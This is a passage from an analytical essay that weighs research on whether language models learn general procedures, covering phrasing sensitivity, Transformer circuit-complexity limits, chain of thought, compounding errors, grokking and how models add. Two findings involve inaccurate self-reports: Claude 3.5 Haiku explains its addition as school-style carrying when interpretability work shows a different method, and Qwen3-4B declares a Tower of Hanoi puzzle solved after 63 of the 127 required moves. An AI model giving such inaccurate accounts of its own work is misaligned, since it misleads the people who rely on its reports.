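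The drop from old problems to new ones is also uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treats the score on the original 100 problems as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that this score also comes from a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not statistically significant if the original problems are treated as a sample.

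Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and allowed for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, half of those eight changes were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed arithmetic as the cause because models such as Gemma2-9B could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, but doing a sum within a longer problem may be harder than doing it alone.

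Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight affected models differently worded instructions and worked solutions. For five of them, the effect was no longer statistically significant with any of four alternative prompts. This does not prove that the effect was absent, particularly with only 100 original problems. Still, a general inability to reason would not easily explain a drop in performance that depends on how the prompt is worded.

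The Alice puzzle gave a much stronger result. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of it in *Alice in Wonderland*. Each version states how many brothers and sisters Alice has, using no number above seven, and asks how many sisters her brother has. They gave GPT-4 each version 60 times. It was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. With 60 attempts, the standard error is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

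Harder arithmetic cannot explain it either, since both versions require only adding one. Models that failed the original puzzle did well on every version of the control questions, such as how many girls there are in total. A common error was to answer M, the number of sisters Alice has, without counting Alice herself.

The versions use different numbers, but two of them also mention the sisters before the brothers. Adding the sentence "Alice is female", which the word "she" already implied, was a cleaner test of phrasing. Average accuracy rose, and some models, including Llama 3 70B, improved markedly. This violates invariance directly, since a redundant sentence should make no difference. Success on the original puzzle is now hard to interpret because it has been public since 2024. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that it was already in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data.

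### Irrelevant facts

Irrelevant statements lowered models' accuracy in GSM-Symbolic far more than new names and numbers did. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some models, including Llama3-8B, did little better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the distracting statement.

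These results may partly reflect normal communication, in which a reader may assume that a detail in a question is there for a reason. A model that uses the detail may therefore be interpreting the question sensibly. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this idea with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their distracting statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, 945 of which were usable. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. On the 117 statements that GPT-5.5 classified as truly irrelevant, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

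GPT-4o, which was also in the original experiment, did well on the filtered problems, so the improvement came from the choice of statements as much as from newer models. But the filter may have made the test too easy. If language models share a tendency to treat some irrelevant facts as relevant, a language model used as the filter would tend to reject the statements that expose it. Another model kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%, so the boundary between relevant and irrelevant statements is unclear, though the losses were negligible with its selection as well. With 117 questions and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test could have missed a small effect.

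Ambiguous wording does not explain every error in the original experiment. One problem is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. A careful reader would ignore last year's prices and answer $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

### Adversarial images and human readers

Chollet sees a parallel in an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon. An attacker produces this error by holding the network's parameters fixed and using the gradient to change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score for "gibbon". Because an image has many thousands of pixels, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. Chollet takes this as evidence that the network processes images in a deeply different way from humans.

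Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such errors can come from real features of the data. A faint texture may distinguish photographs of gibbons reliably enough to help classify new ones, even though people do not see it or would not think to use it. On this view, the classifier has learned a real pattern that people do not rely on. That supports Chollet's point that the network's perception differs from human perception, but weakens the idea that the network has merely failed to generalize. The images come from a deliberate search for failures, so they show that failures exist but not how often ordinary changes cause them.

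Human answers depend on wording too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease. Most preferred the certain option when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, but the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks understanding. But the experiment asked for a preference, with no correct answer to calculate, so it doesn't show that GPT-4's near-total reversal on a puzzle about sisters is humanlike.

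### Scale, reasoning and what remains

It is hard to tell whether phrasing sensitivity shrinks with scale, because a model's accuracy limits how much its results can vary. On the Alice puzzle, most small models were wrong on nearly every version, which made them very consistent. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were right far more often but also fluctuated far more. A model that gets 99% of a test right also has almost no room to vary, so a spread that narrows as models improve may only mean that the questions have become easy for them. A fairer comparison would choose questions for each model so that all the models have about the same accuracy.

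Sclar and colleagues found that larger models in the same family still had large spreads. But when names and numbers were changed, GPT-4o lost almost nothing, while several small models lost 8 points or more. GPT-4o's training also differs from theirs, so its smaller loss may not come from its size. The result still contradicts Chollet's statement that there has been no progress on oversensitivity to phrasing.

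Reasoning before answering helps in some cases. On a harder family puzzle about cousins, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 20%, while o1-preview was right almost every time on all six versions. One plausible reason is that writing out the given facts and the goal first turns many different wordings into similar intermediate steps. But the smaller o1-mini, which also reasons before answering, scored close to zero on the same puzzle.

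On a puzzle about overlapping groups of colleagues, o1-preview scored below 60% on one version and above 80% on another. Nezhurina and colleagues take this as evidence that even the strongest model is not robust. But with 60 attempts per version, the highest and lowest scores on six equally hard versions would differ by about 15 points by chance. The gap of just over 20 points is therefore weaker evidence than GPT-4's reversal.

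Of the four kinds of change, adding irrelevant facts had the largest lasting effect. It lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points, while new names and numbers lowered it by about 3. In the 2026 test, the remaining loss came from statements whose relevance was debatable, so the difficulty is partly in guessing what the questioner meant. Changes of format and wording now affect average scores much less than early experiments suggested, but they still change some individual answers, especially on hard questions. Minimizing prediction loss does not require a model's answers to stay exactly the same when a question is rephrased, so some of this sensitivity may persist in larger models, though these experiments do not show a lower limit to it.

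## Programs a network can represent, with and without written steps

Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* says that for most tasks, either no network of reasonable size can do the job, or one exists but may not be learnable. The first obstacle would be more serious, because neither more data nor a better training method can help if no setting of the parameters produces the right program.

The claim about most tasks is literally true but proves little. An input of 100 bits (zeros and ones) can take about 10³⁰ values, and a yes-or-no task can assign either answer to each. A network design that could represent even half of these tasks would need about 10³⁰ bits of parameters. By the same count, most of these tasks can't be done by any Python program of reasonable length either. Nearly all are random lists of answers that nobody wants to compute. The claim matters for tasks that short programs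 can do, such as addition and sorting.

Chollet thinks networks suit such programs badly because a network is a chain of continuous transformations, whereas carrying a digit is all or nothing. But a continuous function can give exact all-or-nothing answers on whole numbers. If s is the sum of two digits, then

carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

is 0 whenever s is 9 or less and 1 whenever s is 10 or more. For 7 + 6 it gives 4 − 3 = 1. The function rises gradually between 9 and 10, but no two digits have a sum in that gap. A tighter limit on a network is how many operations it can carry out one after another.

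### A single pass through the layers

A Transformer with 100 layers computes each new token by passing vectors through those 100 layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer prompt requires more computation, but the model does the extra computation in parallel, because each layer processes all the tokens at once. This suits procedures whose steps can run at the same time better than the many procedures in which each step needs the result of the step before.

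Theorists study this limit by comparing Transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in ones and zeros and outputs a one or a zero. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is, and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. These circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

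Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that every problem a log-precision Transformer can solve in a single pass lies in TC⁰. Log precision means that the number of bits in each internal value grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to record a position in the input. For example, 10 bits can number 1,024 tokens, and 20 bits about a million. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that such proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Majority gates can compute the averages attention requires in a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

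The theorem rules out a problem only if the problem lies outside TC⁰, and for many problems nobody has proved that. TC⁰ is part of P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Most theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the question is still open. Each impossibility result therefore depends on an assumption.

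| Problem | Class that must be larger than TC⁰ |
|---|---|
| Finding the final order of five objects after a long list of shuffles | NC¹ |
| Deciding whether one-way roads connect one town to another | NL |
| Deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules contradicts itself | P |

NC¹ lies within NL, and NL lies within P, so the assumption in the first row implies the other two.

These limits apply to exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, and they can be very loose in practice. For the list of shuffles, a network can combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, which halves the length of the list. Twenty rounds are enough for more than a million shuffles. If each round takes a few layers, a network of ordinary depth could handle lists far longer than any prompt, and every few extra layers would double that length. Theorists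 do not expect such a shortcut for the problem in the last row.

A circuit of fixed depth can find all the carries in column addition at once, even though addition looks as sequential as these problems because each carry depends on the one before. A carry enters a column if some column to its right has digits that add up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 4357 + 8936, the column sums from right to left are 13, 8, 12 and 12. The 13 produces a carry into the tens column, which goes no further because 8 + 1 is less than 10, and each 12 produces another carry. Adding these carries to the column sums gives 13,293. A circuit can check the condition for every column at the same time, so longer numbers need more gates but no more depth. Even division is in TC⁰, according to work cited in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022).

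Kolaitis and Sengupta also report, in the other direction, that log-precision Transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their vectors may grow with the input. So for numbers of any given length, there is a network that adds them exactly. When a trained model makes mistakes in addition, the reason has to be that training did not find such a network.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limits their theorem does establish to parallelism, a different cause from Chollet's. Engineers can train Transformers on huge datasets because each layer processes all the tokens together. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any equally parallel design will have similar limits, which they call a potential weakness of scaling. But engineers also use gradient descent to fit recurrent networks, which carry their state forward from each token to the next and so perform more sequential steps on longer inputs.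 The limits therefore come from the kind of function being fitted, and other fitted curves need not share them.

### Steps that the model writes and reads back

A language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, instead of answering in a single pass. Each token it writes is added to the input, so the next pass through the layers can use the result of the previous one. A model with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens before its answer can pass information through about 5,000 layers in sequence.

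With written steps, the model no longer has to find all the carries at once. It can write one line per column:

| Line | Digits | Carry received | Total | Digit written | Carry passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 6 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 + 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 + 9 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 + 8 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the written digits from the bottom up gives 13293. For longer numbers, the model simply writes more lines.

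*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain from written steps depends on how their number grows with the input's length. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a Transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and remembers which of a fixed set of states it is in. Tracking the order of five shuffled objects is one such task, with the 120 possible orders as states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

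The proof shows that a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape of symbols and a head that reads, writes and moves one cell at a time. Any algorithm can run on such a machine. For each step of the machine, the Transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the Transformer adds up the past moves and looks for the last time the head was in the same place. For example, if the head moves right, right and left, it is back on the cell it visited at step 2, so the symbol there is the one it wrote at that step.

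Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for Transformers that use fixed-precision numbers. With T written steps, such a Transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained Transformers on tasks such as combining shuffles and squaring a number repeatedly. The models succeeded with written steps once they had more than a small number of layers, but without written steps they needed a great many layers or failed completely.

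Merrill and Sabharwal's construction idealises attention and slightly changes how a Transformer rescales its numbers. Later work has removed some of the idealisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that Transformers with the usual form of attention can also imitate any Turing machine. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which every parameter takes one of three values, although the number of layers grows slowly with the length of the computation. A real model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it cannot run a procedure forever, but a real computer also has limited memory.

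The researchers choose the parameters in these proofs by hand, so the proofs do not show that gradient descent would find them. The proofs do refute the first half of Chollet's claim for models that write out their steps, since a frozen Transformer can represent any program that finishes in a reasonable time. Chollet could reply that feeding tokens back is an addition to the curve, but every chatbot already does this to produce more than one token.

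### Errors in long procedures

A model that represents a procedure may still slip while carrying it out. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then a run of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. The number of steps that a run survives with probability s is therefore

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Less than one percentage point of extra accuracy makes the run ten times as long, so a small gain in single-step accuracy may let a model do far longer tasks. But Chollet requires a program to work at every length, and no accuracy below 100% is enough for that.

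Steps are not always independent, and this can make a model more reliable, because a model that reads its own working may correct its mistakes. If a model with p = 0.99 corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and half of its runs get through 693 steps without one, instead of 69.

One error can also make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that involved no planning. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total, without writing any intermediate steps. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more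 than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, larger models did better, and the largest were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even for the largest models. One explanation is that training a model to predict text makes it likely to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

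Another way to stop errors from leading to more errors is to hide the earlier steps from the model. In one set-up in *LEAD* (2026), the model sees only the current position of a puzzle and produces a single move. But this makes some errors impossible to correct, because a position that is wrong but legal looks no different from a correct one.

Sinha and colleagues also asked models to do many additions in a single turn. Without written steps, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not reliably add more than six numbers from the list. The TC⁰ theorem does not explain this failure, which occurs far below the theoretical limit. A circuit of fixed depth can add up a list of numbers, and the researchers note that the task is parallelizable in theory.

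Reasoning models did much better. With a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps had been independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one lasting error per 10,000 steps. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models can probably do more.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known evidence that reasoning models break down on long procedures comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size.

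| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present | 11 for n = 3 |
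| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the researchers also put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

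A sharp collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi does not by itself show that a model has stopped reasoning, because the solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk. The table shows how often a run would succeed if every move were equally reliable.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Success if p = 0.99 | Success if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
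| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results match neither column. It was almost perfect with five disks, as in the last column, but with eight or more disks nearly all the solutions in its reasoning were wrong. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. Its first mistake also came at irregular points, after about 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve.

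*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle by always using ten disks and asking only for the first c moves. It also shuffles the disks' labels, so a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, in a way that fits a build-up of small random errors. On this evidence, length alone can produce a collapse, though it does not explain all of Claude's results.

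### The replies

Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. One objection is that long solutions exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not the one with 13 (about 82,000). Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse came at seven to nine disks, which Lawsen accepts is well below the limit. He suggests that the models stopped to keep their answers short, and cites one output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That could explain why the reasoning became shorter, but not why the models made wrong moves. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

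The objection about River Crossing is stronger. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people, as it did in the original experiment, so models were marked wrong on cases that no one could solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same point and repeats the test with solvable cases only. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases from their revised version, but most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

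Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves, so accumulated slips cannot explain that failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit Chollet's view that familiarity decides what a model can solve. But they did not examine the training data, and the puzzles also differ in how they are solved. A short rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires searching among several possible crossings.

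Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. The models nearly always got it right, although he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state the procedure, but not that they could carry it out. The program is a standard textbook example, so they may have memorised it.

Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish reasoning from execution. They argue that the models in the Apple experiment had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, but failed to execute it fully. That may be a fair defence of the models' reasoning, but Chollet's complaint about programs still applies, because a procedure that goes wrong after 40 moves does not work on every valid input. The complaint is weaker when a model can write the program and have a computer run it, a case Chollet excludes from his figures on addition.

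Newer experiments still find such failures. In one run reported in *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, solved a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly up to move 22, then made an invalid move by placing disk 5 on disk 3. More invalid moves followed, and its answer ended at move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was solved, although a solution takes at least 127 moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning models and nine puzzles, and also attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to local errors that compound. But models released within a few months of each other can break down at very different lengths, as with GPT-5 at 2,176 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 120.

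## Programs that gradient descent finds

A network may learn a procedure that works for only some inputs, even if it could represent an exact one. Chollet's main example in Deep Learning with Python is addition.

### How well language models add

Chollet gives no source for his figure of about 70% accuracy without tools, and its meaning depends on how long the numbers are. If every column were equally reliable, 70% accuracy would mean getting 91.5% of columns right on four-digit numbers and 99% on 35-digit numbers.

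Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model had to answer in a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%, and all three did worse on larger numbers. The models all have six to eight billion parameters, so size explains little of the gap. Llama3.1-8B is the newest, and its developers trained it on far more text. Chollet's figure is therefore not a fixed property of fitted curves. Still, Llama3.1-8B got 200 sums wrong, all of which a child can do with a pencil, and this is the pattern he describes.

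The figure does not fit reasoning models that write out their steps, since GPT-5 completed long runs of additions in Sinha and colleagues' test. Models that answered directly did far worse on it.

### Grokking

Accuracy does not show which rule a network has learned, so researchers also examine the internal workings of trained networks. The clearest results come from small networks trained on a single task. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that such networks sometimes went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after they had fitted their training data. This delayed improvement, which they called grokking, contradicts Chollet's 2021 prediction that a network trained for long enough will memorise its data and stop generalising.

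Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

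A clock with 12 numbers shows the method. Each step round the face is 30°, so 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the angle of 2. The network works with sines and cosines of these angles and combines them with the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Since cos 240° is −0.5, cos 180° is −1 and sin 180° is 0, the cosine of the sum is 0.5. A similar identity gives a sine of 0.87, and the only angle with both values is 60°.

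With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only 3.2° apart, so a slight inaccuracy could turn one answer into the next. The network avoids this by using five circles at once, on which the angle between neighbours is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. It scores each possible answer by taking the cosine of the angle between that answer and the correct sum on each circle, then adding the five cosines. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it about −2.

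To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, and accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved accuracy. Replacing the network's output scores with those from the trigonometric formula lowered the loss on test pairs to about a fifth, because the network had learned a slightly noisy version of the formula.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only during the last stage. The network lost the memorised answers because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step and so favours solutions that need less total weight. Their networks did not grok without such a penalty, although the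 paper cites other researchers who argue that grokking can occur without an explicit one.

Gradient descent therefore found a continuous operation, rotation, that gives the right discrete answers. But the training pairs covered nearly a third of a small table and included all 113 numbers, so the network was never tested on unfamiliar or longer numbers. Chollet could call this a densely sampled surface, and the experiment does not rule that out.

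Small Transformers also learn modular multiplication, by a method that researchers at first found hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 can be written as 3² and 4 as 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives the product of 2 and 4 as 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7. Researchers had earlier looked for waves suited to addition and found a dense mixture of them. The same network looks simple when it is described with waves suited to multiplication. A learned method can therefore seem disordered because researchers have described it in the wrong terms.

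A network's design affects how long it spends memorising. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the network in advance, for example by making it treat a + b and b + a alike, to remove freedom it could use to memorise. The paper reports faster generalisation on modular addition and also tests multiplication. The network is still trained by gradient descent, so a long memorising phase can be avoided without changing the training method.

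### Addition inside language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about what they learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe it as a bag of heuristics. In Llama3-8B, they found a neuron, a unit within a layer that becomes active for certain inputs, that responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. The subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 activates it. If other neurons favoured answers ending in 8, and others favoured answers below 165, each heuristic would support many wrong answers, but only 158 would have the support of all three.

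The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the sums that fitted it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Sums the model got wrong matched slightly more of these neurons than sums it got right, so the errors were not due to a lack of heuristics. In the sums it got wrong, the neurons gave the right answer less total support.

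This mechanism is the closest to Chollet's description, since a vote among rough rules will give wrong answers for some inputs. It still differs from a database of answers, because no single neuron stores the answer to 226 − 68. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage where the model was good at arithmetic. They became more settled with further training, and unlike in grokking, no exact method replaced them.

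Nikankin and colleagues caution that they sorted the neurons by patterns people can recognise, and the model may use different ones. They also studied models that receive a number such as 226 as a single token. Column addition needs separate digits, so a model with one token per digit might learn a different method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found more order in similar models, including GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied. They report that GPT-J represents a number as a position on a line together with positions on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. They call the combination a helix. To add two numbers, the model rotates each circle, much as the small network does. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

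| Steps on the circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on one sum, replacing the hidden state of the first number with that of a different number, and measuring how far the model's answer moved towards the new sum. A hidden state rebuilt from the helix alone had about 86% of the effect of the real one. They also found that attention heads copy both numbers to the last token, the middle layers build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the use of trigonometric identities there remains a hypothesis.

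Rotation is a general method, which counts against Chollet's account, but using it does not guarantee correct answers. GPT-J still gets almost a fifth of these sums wrong. One likely reason is that numbers such as 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100 steps, so a little noise can make the model confuse them. The smaller circles help, because 95 and 96 are on opposite sides of the circle of two steps.

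Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a third version in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). For 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at the same time. One looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, in a memorised table of one-digit sums, which gives an answer ending in 5. The other estimates the answer as roughly 92. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence about the program it runs.

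These accounts may describe much the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using the circle of two, and the path for the last digit needs only the circle of ten. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as one part of a more complicated mechanism. Whether the whole mechanism counts as an algorithm depends partly on how the word is defined, but the range of sums it can handle is a factual matter. The two-path method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. For 4357 + 8936 = 13,293, the estimate must be within 0.04% of the answer. Column addition has no such limit because it doesn't estimate the total.

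Within their range, though, these mechanisms are more general than Chollet's picture of interpolating between remembered sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the component for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the model was using the same small procedure even where nobody had written a sum.

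Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It represents the months in a circle and could have rotated that circle directly, as the small network would, but it uses its general mechanism for base-10 addition instead. Goodfire, the company behind the research, cautions in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the explanation is incomplete, because the researchers had to amplify the circles to many times their natural size to change the model's answer.

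### Sums longer than any in training

A program for addition has to work on numbers of any length, so length generalization (success on inputs longer than any in training) is a direct test of Chollet's claim. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported an influential early negative result. It tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a planning problem whose solutions combine many small steps. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. After extensive training on small problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect at those sizes but failed on larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces seen in training, without learning the general procedure.

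Those models are now outdated, and current reasoning models carry out far longer calculations in writing. The experiment also could not show whether the failure came from gradient descent itself or from something more specific. Later work on addition points to two such specific causes.

The way a Transformer keeps track of position can make it fail to add numbers longer than those it was trained on. To add 4357 and 8936, it has to match the 7 with the 6, which is five tokens later if each digit and the plus sign is one token. The distance is 21 tokens for 20-digit numbers and 22 for 21-digit numbers. A network trained on numbers of at most 20 digits has never had to match digits 22 tokens apart, and the vectors that mark later positions may not have been trained at all. It can therefore pair the wrong digits even if it has learned to add two digits correctly.

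The order in which a model writes the digits of a sum also matters. If it writes from left to right, it must work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. If it writes the units first, it can work out the carries one at a time, so the network has a much simpler rule to learn.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They wrote numbers with the units digit first and labelled each digit with its place in its own number, so that the 7 and the 6 had the same label. During training they started the count at random values, so the models also learned the labels needed for longer numbers. They also reused the same layers several times in one pass. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their models reached up to 99% accuracy on sums of 100-digit numbers. If errors in different columns are independent,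 99% accuracy means about one wrong column in 10,000.

This is a serious problem for Chollet's explanation. The model was still a curve that gradient descent fitted to a fixed set of sums, yet it worked on sums five times as long as any in that set. Chollet could argue that the engineers supplied the hard part by labeling which digits belong together. Those labels do provide place value, one of the two concepts he names as a poor fit, but the network still had to learn the other, carrying, from examples, along with the one-digit sums. However, the result is not exact, so it does not meet his standard of a program that works on every input.

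Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the standard Transformer and changed the training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, they trained a model to add numbers of up to 10 digits, had it add slightly longer ones, added its answers to the training data and trained it again. After they repeated this many times, the model could add 100-digit numbers, with no sign of a limit. On some other tasks, they also had to filter out answers that were likely to be wrong.

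The model generated the longer examples itself, so the first round of training must have produced a rule that worked on sums slightly longer than those in its data. That is local generalization in Chollet's sense, but repeating it got the model to sums ten times as long as the original ones. It does not give any single frozen model the ability to add at every length, because each extension required more training. A child who has learned to carry can add longer numbers without another lesson.

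### Inferring programs and laws

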